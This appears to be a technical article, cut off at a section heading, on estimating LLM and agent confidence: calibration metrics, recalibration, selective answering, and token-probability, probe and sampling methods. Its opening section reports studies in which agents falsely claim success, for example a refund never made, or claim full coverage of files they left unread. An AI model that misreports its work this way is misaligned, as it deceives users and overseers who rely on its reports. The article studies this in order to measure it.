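# Why the uncertainty of LLM agent responses is hard to estimate, and what LLM judges offer instead

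## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. An LLM agent is such a model with access to tools, such as a booking database, so that it can act on a request as well as reply to it. Both make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Research on uncertainty quantification tries to estimate the probability that each answer is right. Weather forecasting had one of the basic measures by 1950, and machine-learning researchers later applied these measures to image classifiers, but model developers seldom publish them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks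 but no figure for whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) opens with an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, although the database has no record of either. The paper counts how often such false claims occur in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a suite of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task calls for. Of 1,797 airline runs, 393 failed, and in 45% of the failures the agent's last message claimed success. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, roughly one claim in nine was false. A claim of success is therefore some evidence that the agent did the work, but it doesn't help a reader tell which claims are false. On longer jobs it can be much weaker evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming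 Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews the final report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

For the rebooked flight, we can ask both how likely it is that the agent actually made the change and how good its work is by stated criteria. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* supplies some of these criteria. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer, and it must refuse requests that break the rules. An agent can fail these criteria and still leave the right flight in the database. Advani cites work on the predecessor suite, *τ-bench* (2024), in which 27 to 78% of the runs scored as successes contained procedural violations.

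A confidence score estimates how likely a response is to be correct. To assess quality, developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade the output of a model or agent. The judge checks the output against written criteria, a list of requirements that often have points attached. Many papers call this list a rubric.

### Scores, outcomes and metrics

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write an agent run (their word is "trajectory") as

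$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting situation, each $a$ is an action such as a database query or a message, and each $o$ is what comes back. The correctness label $Y$ is 1 if the run achieves its goal and 0 if it does not. The confidence score $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that should track the probability that $Y = 1$. It may come from the model's token probabilities or internal states, from agreement among repeated samples, or from a percentage the model writes out when asked. For the metrics the origin makes no difference, since they need only one $c$ and one $Y$ per run.

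Confidence in this sense applies to a particular answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from uncertainty, which applies to the question. For example, a model asked to name a French city may spread its probability over dozens of correct replies. They also warn that the choice of correctness label can change an experiment's conclusions. In the flight case, a program gets the label from the database. When no program can do that, an LLM judge often supplies the label. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) used an LLM judge and found 90–95% agreement with human experts on a subset, so some of its labels are probably wrong, and label errors affect every metric below.

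A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate at every level:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right; the example is from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a standard source for these definitions. No finite sample can confirm the equation for every possible $p$, so in practice researchers sort the scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across $M$ bins, weighted by the number of runs in each:

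$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of runs in bin $m$ that succeeded and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2.$$

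Discrimination is a different property: how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counted as half a win,

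$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0).$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Ten tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, reports a confidence of 0.9 each time, and succeeds at six. All ten runs fall into one bin, so ECE is $|0.6 - 0.9| = 0.30$. The Brier score is $(6 \times 0.1^2 + 4 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.33$. Every success has the same confidence as every failure, so AUROC is 0.5.

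Replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 lowers ECE to 0 and the Brier score to $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$, and leaves AUROC at 0.5. The confidence scores are now perfectly calibrated on these ten tasks, but they don't help find the four failures because they are all the same.

The table adds two scores that partly separate the successful runs from the failed ones. Both give a higher value to five runs, four of which succeeded, and a lower value to the other five, two of which succeeded.

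| Confidence on the ten runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for the better five, 0.4 for the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 for the better five, 0.85 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The last row has the same ECE as the first and the same ranking as the third. A score can be overconfident without discriminating poorly, and vice versa.

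The Brier score reacts to both. Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition that shows how. Group the runs by the confidence $c_k$ they received, and write $\bar{y}_k$ for the success rate in group $k$ and $\bar{y}$ for the overall rate:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

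For the constant 0.9 this gives $0.09 - 0 + 0.24$. Remapping to 0.6 removes the 0.09 and leaves the other terms unchanged. Resolution lowers the third score's result by a further 0.04 because its groups differ in success rate. The base-rate term depends on the tasks and the agent, so Brier scores from two test sets of different difficulty are hard to compare.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that anyone can push ECE towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time, as in the second row. They still rate AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems too strong, because a user given the second row's score learns nothing about any single run.

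ECE also depends on how the confidence values are binned. If the values in the third row were swapped, so that the better five runs got 0.4 and the worse five got 0.8, ECE would be 0.40 with a separate bin for each value. With a single bin, ECE would be 0 because mean confidence and success rate are both 0.6, even though the score would rank the worse runs above the better ones. Real studies use more than one bin, but Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal counts, can still change which method scores best.

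### Recalibration

The step from 0.9 to 0.6 is an example of recalibration, which means using labelled examples to correct a score after the model produces it. Guo and colleagues made the practice common in deep learning after finding that a modern 110-layer image classifier was on average far more confident than accurate, while the average confidence of an old 5-layer one roughly matched its accuracy. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the most popular methods. Platt scaling takes the raw score $z$ (the network's output before conversion to a probability) and fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(az + b)$ matches the labels as well as possible, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and minimises the squared error against the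 labels, without assuming a sigmoid curve.

Both methods need held-out data, meaning labelled runs that play no part in the final test. The ten-task example broke this rule, since the 0.6 came from the same ten runs that produced an ECE of 0. An agent whose true success rate is 60% will often succeed at five or seven tasks out of ten, and a correction based on those runs would be off by ten percentage points. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out data and the later cases come from the same distribution. A correction fitted on simple date changes may fail on group bookings. Neither method adds much discrimination. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC, while isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties but cannot reverse their order.

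### Answering only above a threshold

Much of the practical use of a confidence score lies in selective answering: the system answers, or acts, only when $c$ reaches a threshold $t$, and otherwise declines or calls a human. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result with two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(c \ge t), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr(Y = 0 \mid c \ge t).$$

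Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score discriminates, also lowers risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. In the ten-task example, a threshold of 0.5 on the third score leaves five tasks answered, one of them wrongly, so the selective risk is 20%, compared with 40% when every task is answered. The overconfident fourth score does equally well with a threshold of 0.9. A constant score, calibrated or not, only allows answering everything or nothing. The gains can be large when the score ranks answers well. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier with an error rate of about 6.5% and used labelled data to choose a threshold that guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 1%. On new images, the classifier answered 79% of the time and was wrong on 0.9% of the images it answered.

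Ranking is enough there because labelled data fix the threshold. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from costs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

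$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. Take $t = 0.8$, so that a mistake costs 4 points. The agent that reports 0.9 and succeeds 60% of the time attempts every task and loses $0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 = 1$ point per task. After recalibration to 0.6 it declines them all and scores 0, which is dull but better. Ordinary benchmarks correspond to $t = 0$: a mistake costs no more than an "I don't know", and guessing always pays.

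### Chance and missing knowledge

A confidence of 0.5 can arise in two ways. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is at 50/50 on both, but only the second can be settled with a dictionary. Uncertainty from chance, or from ambiguity in the question, is called aleatoric, while uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic. An agent should handle the two differently. If the customer asks for "the Friday flight" and there are two, the agent should ask which one. If it does not know the baggage rule, it should look it up.

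In theory the two are separable. Imagine many models, with parameters $\theta$, that all fit the training data. The entropy $H$ (a measure of spread) of their averaged prediction then splits exactly:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\bigr) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the average spread within each model. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which measures how much the models' predictions differ. For the coin, every model gives 50/50, so the epistemic term is zero. For "kichwa", half the models might give "head" with certainty and the other half "tail", so all the uncertainty is epistemic. But a deployed LLM has a single set of parameters, so, as Lin and colleagues note, the epistemic term is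 zero by construction. The formula then attributes all uncertainty to chance, including the part that comes from ignorance.

Calibration does not show whether a model's uncertainty comes from chance or from missing information. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heads with 50% probability, either because the coin is fair or because the model cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. The prediction is calibrated in both cases. The paper proposes training on two independent answers to each question and giving the model one answer as input when it predicts the other. If the model has learned that the coin is fair, the first flip does not change its prediction for the second. If the coin might equally well land heads 90% or 10% of the time, a first head should raise the prediction for the second flip from 0.5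 to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The size of this increase measures the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias. The method requires collecting a second independent answer for every question.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tried a more indirect test on a small model trained on artificial questions. When the prompt already contained an answer, the model changed its prediction on epistemic questions but not on aleatoric ones. However, each question included a marker of its type, which real questions lack.

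The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. Kirchhof et al. argue that conversation blurs the distinction further, because a system that can ask a follow-up question can reduce the ambiguity of "the Friday flight", which would otherwise be irreducible.

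## Confidence computed from token probabilities, internal states and repeated samples

Apart from asking a model how sure it is, researchers can compute a confidence score from three sources. The first is the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The second is the model's internal states, the long vectors of numbers it computes in producing those probabilities. The third is a set of repeated answers to the same question, which shows whether the answer is stable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 35 methods into these three groups and a fourth for self-assessment. It also records how many answers and how much access to the model each method needs, and whether the method requires prior training on labelled examples.

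Other surveys divide the field differently. Liu and colleagues divide it by whether the uncertainty arises in the prompt, the reasoning, the parameters or the prediction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists similar sources and groups the methods into single-pass, consensus-based, ensemble and Bayesian ones. The last two compare the predictions of several sets of parameters, and Liu and colleagues consider standard Bayesian approaches too computationally demanding for the largest models. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) treats access as an important distinction: open-box methods need the model's internals or probabilities, while closed-box methods need only its text.

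Semantic entropy, probably the best-known method in the field, measures how widely sampled answers spread across distinct meanings. The classification schemes place it in different categories. Kang and colleagues list it under both token probabilities and output consistency. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes it the first member of a separate class. Abbasli and colleagues classify it as open-box, although a later version works from text alone.

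*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the stage of the model's computation they measure, which is the most useful scheme for understanding why they fail. A model's components write updates into a running vector, the hidden state. The model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the resulting texts have meanings. Each stage is derived from the one before and loses some information, so a method that measures a late stage cannot recover what earlier steps discarded. For example, token probabilities don't determine the full hidden state, and a list of meanings omits the wording.

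### Token probabilities

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the tokens it has already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and, for simplicity, every word is one token with probability 0.9. The answer "Canberra" has probability 0.9. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. Both state the same fact, but the longer one looks much less certain. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms over the $T$ tokens:

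$$c_{\text{norm}} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Bigr).$$

This length-normalised score is 0.9 for both answers. Its inverse is perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v).$$

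A chosen token with probability 0.5 might have one alternative, also at 0.5, or fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. The sequence probability is the same either way, but the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with one alternative and 2.65 with fifty. To score a whole answer, researchers take the mean or the maximum of the entropy $H_t$ over its tokens.

These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. They need only one answer and no labels. On short factual questions they can rank answers quite well, provided the method doesn't count every word equally. Kang and colleagues tested MARS, which raises each token's probability to a power that reflects how much the token contributes to answering the question. On 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.763 with Llama-3 8B, a small open model, and 0.792 with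 GPT-4o-mini. LARS passes the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities to a small network trained on labelled answers. It reached 0.861 with Llama-3 8B and 0.852 with GPT-4o-mini, the best TriviaQA results in the comparison for both models.

A plain average over tokens is much weaker. Take a 20-token answer about a treaty in which 19 tokens have probability 0.99 and the year has 0.3. The length-normalised score is 0.93 because the 19 likely tokens outweigh the doubtful one. With all the weight on the year, the score would be 0.3. Xia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on two multiple-choice sets, TruthfulQA and SciQ, and found that perplexity ranked answers close to randomly. On SciQ, accuracy on the remaining answers fell as they discarded more of the answers that were doubtful by perplexity.

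Wording also distorts the probability, and length normalisation doesn't correct this. A model that puts all its probability on Canberra as the answer may still split it among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "That would be Canberra". If it splits the probability evenly over ten wordings, each gets 0.1. A low probability can therefore come from uncertainty about the fact or from the many ways to phrase it, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two.

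### After post-training

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, which pushes token probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The reward in this later training does not require the probabilities to match success rates. Abbasli and colleagues cite a finding that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Xia and colleagues cite 2022 work that links overconfidence to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

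A model can become less well calibrated and still discriminate between its correct and incorrect answers. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict errors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using features of the token probabilities and of repeated samples. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.893 for the base model and 0.884 for the tuned one. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it was 0.906 for the base model and 0.929 for the tuned one. The two versions make different mistakes, so small differences in AUROC mean little, but the tuned model clearly retains the information needed to rank its answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

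Recalibration can help if the only problem is that confidence is too high or too low overall. The common method for token probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution without changing which token is most likely. Abbasli and colleagues report that scaling improved Mistral 7B's confidence estimates, but warn that it may not capture missing knowledge.

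Models that reason at length before answering raise a harder problem. By the time such a model writes "Canberra", its reasoning has usually settled on that answer, so the token's probability may be close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor. The quantity of interest is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r).$$

Nobody can compute this sum in full. Kang and colleagues describe an approximation called UQAC. It uses the model's attention weights to trace the answer back to the reasoning tokens it depends on most, then sums over a reduced set of alternatives for those tokens. Sampling several complete answers with their reasoning is a simpler approximation and doesn't require access to the attention weights.

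### Which providers return them

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but for closed models the provider decides whether to expose them. OpenAI's API reference lists an option to include log probabilities with the model's messages, but support depends on the model and its settings. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to use them as a cheap confidence signal for classification. Log probabilities are not available for reasoning output, so the user turned reasoning off, but still got an empty list after asking for the answer in a fixed JSON format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini.

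Newer models may no longer offer this option. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max", with no setting that turns reasoning off. The vendor EvoLink says on its blog that GPT-6 Astra rejects the log probability parameter. This is weak evidence, but it fits the restriction that forum users describe.

Anthropic offers an interface for developers who already use OpenAI's software, but its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, marks both parameters that request token probabilities as "ignored". A developer who sends them may not notice, because the interface drops most unsupported fields without an error message. Anyone building on the strongest models from these two companies should plan to work without token probabilities.

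### Internal states

The hidden state is a vector, often with thousands of entries, that each layer of the model updates in turn. A probe is a small classifier that takes this vector as its input. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

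$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

matches the labels as well as possible, where $h$ is the saved hidden state and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used in Platt scaling. Some probes replace this formula with a small neural network. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computing cost to an answer. The expense lies in collecting labels, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which excludes models available only through an API.

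Probes are among the best methods for short questions with a definite answer. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, is based on the observation that a model's hidden layers carry signals about whether the model treats a statement as true. It is a small network trained on true and false sentences about several topics. In tests by Kang and colleagues with Llama-3 8B, SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.850 on TriviaQA and 0.815 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.799 and 0.699 for semantic entropy.

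Other methods use the attention weights, which govern how much each new token draws on each earlier one. Lookback Lens computes, for every attention head, the share of attention that goes to the supplied documents rather than to the text the model has just written. A classifier trained on these shares predicts whether a passage is factual. The method suits questions whose answer should come from a document, such as an airline's baggage policy.

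Methods that use internal states without labels have been less reliable. INSIDE samples several answers, takes a hidden state from each, and measures how widely these vectors spread. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was only 0.711 in tests by Kang and colleagues. Xia and colleagues found it close to guessing on TruthfulQA and worse than guessing on GSM8K.

Liang and colleagues tested how much a model's hidden states contain that its output doesn't by giving a classifier more and more information. They began with features of the model's answer and 20 further samples, grouped by meaning, then added token probabilities, hidden states and finally the updates from individual components. On TriviaQA, AUROC for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.871 to 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910 with these additions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.882 to 0.894, 0.899 and 0.900. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the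 extra information added almost nothing.

The gains are real but small. Liang and colleagues also isolated the part of the hidden state that the model's output layer expresses only weakly. This part predicted correctness well on its own but added almost nothing once the classifier had the rest of the hidden state. These results give little support to the idea that a model's internal states contain a lot of information about its errors that never reaches the output. However, the hidden state helped most where the model was confident but wrong, which is where the other methods perform poorly.

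The main weakness of any trained score is poor transfer to new domains and models. A classifier learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training set. If the model's errors there are mostly on obscure subjects, the probe may learn to detect obscurity, which doesn't help it catch arithmetic errors. A new version of the model also requires retraining the probe, because its internal states are different. Kang and colleagues list transfer across domains and models among the main difficulties of trained methods, and they consider untrained methods generally more robust when the data change.

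In their results, SAPLMA falls to 0.651 on FactScore-Bio, where the model writes short biographies, below semantic entropy's 0.682. This isn't a clean test of transfer, because a biography contains many facts and every method compared does poorly on it. Still, SAPLMA's advantage on TriviaQA doesn't carry over to longer text.

### Repeated samples

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text. The model answers the same question several times, at a temperature that lets it sometimes choose less likely tokens, and the method measures how well the answers agree. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should give that answer nearly every time, but if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Some methods also rephrase the question or insert meaningless characters to see whether the answer changes.

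For multiple-choice questions, the share of samples that match the most common answer is enough. Free text needs a measure of similarity $s$, and the confidence in an answer $y$ is its average similarity to $M$ further samples:

$$c(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y, y_i).$$

SelfCheckGPT (2023) popularized this kind of consistency check for models behind an API. It compares the original answer with new samples from the same model and uses no probabilities or internal states. The choice of similarity measure $s$ matters a lot. Word overlap can mislead, since "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" share three of their four words but contradict each other. An entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, is a better option. When Xia and colleagues compared several similarity measures on TriviaQA, the average entailment score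 had the highest AUROC of all the methods they tested.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further by grouping the answers. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by an entailment model or an LLM.
3. Give each cluster $C_k$ a probability by adding up the probabilities of its answers.
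4. Compute the entropy over the clusters: $\text{SE} = -\sum_k P(C_k)\ln P(C_k)$.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues published discrete semantic entropy, a version of semantic entropy that doesn't need token probabilities. It uses the fraction of samples in each cluster as that cluster's probability.

Suppose ten samples for the question about Australia all have different wordings, but six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Discrete semantic entropy is

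$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

If the ten wordings were counted as separate answers, the entropy would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. It would still be 2.30 if all ten meant Canberra, whereas semantic entropy would fall to 0. Grouping answers by meaning removes the effect of wording, which distorts confidence computed from token probabilities.

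Published formulas for semantic entropy differ, and the choice can change which set of answers looks more uncertain. Kang and colleagues print a version that averages $-\ln P(C_k)$ over the clusters, weighting each equally regardless of size. With sample shares as probabilities, this version gives 1.34 nats for the example. It can also make the model look less certain when it gives a single stray answer than when its answers are tied. Nine answers for Canberra and one for Sydney give 1.20 nats, while an even split gives 0.69. The formula in step 4 gives 0.33 for the nine-to-one split and 0.69 for the tie.

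Semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, and a user may want a score for the particular answer they received. A group of methods from 2024 provides both from the same samples. They build a matrix of similarities between every pair of answers, then add up each row to get that answer's degree $D_{jj}$. With $m$ samples,

$$c(y_j) = \frac{D_{jj}}{m}, \qquad U(x) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(m - D_{jj}).$$

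If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 otherwise, each Canberra answer gets a confidence of 0.6, each Sydney answer 0.3 and the Melbourne answer 0.1. The uncertainty of the question is 0.54. A related score, based on the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the same similarities, equals the number of clusters, here three. When similarities lie between 0 and 1, this second score becomes a kind of fractional count, so there is no need to decide whether two partly overlapping answers mean the same thing. *The Origins of Stochasticity* found that these two scores, known as Deg and EigV, performed best overall across its models, datasets and tasks.

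### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The table gives AUROC values from Kang and colleagues for Llama-3 8B. SAR weights tokens and whole answers by relevance. Eccentricity measures how far the sampled answers lie from their common centre.

| Method | What it uses | TriviaQA | GSM8K | FactScore-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | token probabilities, trained | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| MARS | token probabilities | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
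| SAPLMA | hidden states, trained | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| INSIDE | hidden states of several samples | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.636 |
| SAR | token probabilities and samples | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | token probabilities and samples | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Eccentricity | samples only | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 |

On trivia, the three sample-based scores at the bottom are nearly equal, and eccentricity needs no token probabilities, which helps users of closed models. Using labels adds another 0.04 to 0.05 on trivia and more on mathematics. On biographies, the methods all score similarly low. Semantic entropy changed little with GPT-4o-mini, at 0.813, 0.735 and 0.681.

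These rankings don't hold across studies. Xia and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B and found that on GSM8K, semantic entropy was among the three best methods and INSIDE was worse than guessing. In the table, these two methods are only 0.01 apart on GSM8K. The studies used different versions of Llama and compared different sets of methods. Xia and colleagues had the 8B model grade its own answers, which may have added errors to the labels. *The Origins of Stochasticity* also concludes that results depend on the type of task and the generation settings. A method that does best on one benchmark therefore needs to be tested again on the questions it is meant for.

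Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and with a reasoning model each sample includes the reasoning. Comparing the answers takes less computing. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which need at most 90 entailment checks, usually by a much smaller model. Abbasli and colleagues cite evidence that entailment models have difficulty detecting precise differences in meaning. If the entailment model misses the difference between a right date and a wrong one, it groups the two answers together and the entropy comes out too low.

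API rules also affect repeated sampling. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. EvoLink lists temperature and log probabilities among the parameters that GPT-6 Astra rejects. If so, a developer can still sample repeatedly but can't set how varied the samples are. Semantic entropy depends on that setting, since almost any model gives nearly the same answer each time at a temperature near zero.

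Semantic entropy probes avoid most of the computation needed to measure semantic entropy. Researchers compute semantic entropy for a set of training questions, then train a probe to predict from a single hidden state whether it will be high or low. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, because the training target comes from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs one pass through the model and access to its internals. Because it is trained to predict semantic entropy, it also learns that measure's mistakes.

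### Ten copies of the same mistake

If all ten samples mean Sydney, they form one cluster with probability 1, and semantic entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. Ten samples that mean Canberra also give 0. The score measures how much the answers vary, and a model that has learned something false can repeat it as consistently as something true.

No formula that uses only the spread of meanings can fix this. Liang and colleagues give the general argument that if two cases look identical at the stage a method measures, but one answer is right and the other is wrong, no function of those measurements can distinguish them. The degree-based score is 0 in both cases, and each answer gets a confidence of 1. Some methods that add token probabilities fail in the same way. CoCoA multiplies the average dissimilarity between answers by one minus the answer's probability. When the samples agree completely, the first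 factor is 0, so the product is 0 however low the probability is.

This sets a minimum error rate for selective answering. Suppose a system faces 100 questions and its samples agree completely on 50 of them, but 5 of those 50 answers are wrong. Even the strictest threshold on semantic entropy accepts all 50, because they have the same score, so the selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) stays at 10%. Tightening the threshold reduces this risk only while some of the remaining errors come from samples that disagree.

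Ten samples can be too few. If the model answers Canberra 7% of the time and Sydney otherwise, the chance that Canberra never appears in ten samples is $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%. More samples would reveal the alternative, and the token probabilities of a single answer might too. Neither helps if the model has almost no chance of answering Canberra.

An earlier stage of a model's computation may still show uncertainty that its answers do not. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which a very small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Their larger experiment suggests that such signals are limited. As they restricted the test to questions on which the model was increasingly confident, errors became harder to predict from every stage, including the hidden state. On open-ended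 questions, the hidden state still predicted errors better than the other stages did, but the most confident errors were again the hardest to detect.

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that were hard for leading models of 2024, Xia and colleagues found that dropping the answers with the least agreement did not improve accuracy, whether they measured agreement by entailment or by discrete semantic entropy. Two forms of self-assessment ranked the answers best. They conclude that methods based on agreement cannot estimate missing knowledge well when too much of it is missing.

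Repeated samples from larger models may disagree less. *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports that, among the open models it tested, larger ones had lower uncertainty by every method. This is good to the extent that larger models are also right more often. But if they mostly repeat their remaining errors from sample to sample, comparing samples will catch a smaller share of those errors.

Information from outside the model can break the agreement among its repeated samples, though the results so far are uneven. Kang and colleagues tested a method in which several LLMs collaborate. It had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini (0.933), but only 0.632 on TriviaQA with Llama-3 8B. On the same trivia questions, a method that checks answers against Google search results reached 0.672, while semantic entropy reached 0.799.

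## Confidence that models state about their own work

Self-assessment means asking the model whether its own answer is right. This method ranked answers best in Xia and colleagues' test on SimpleQA. The confidence score can be the probability of the word "True", a percentage the model writes out, or an estimate based on hedging words such as "probably".

### P(True), percentages and hedging words

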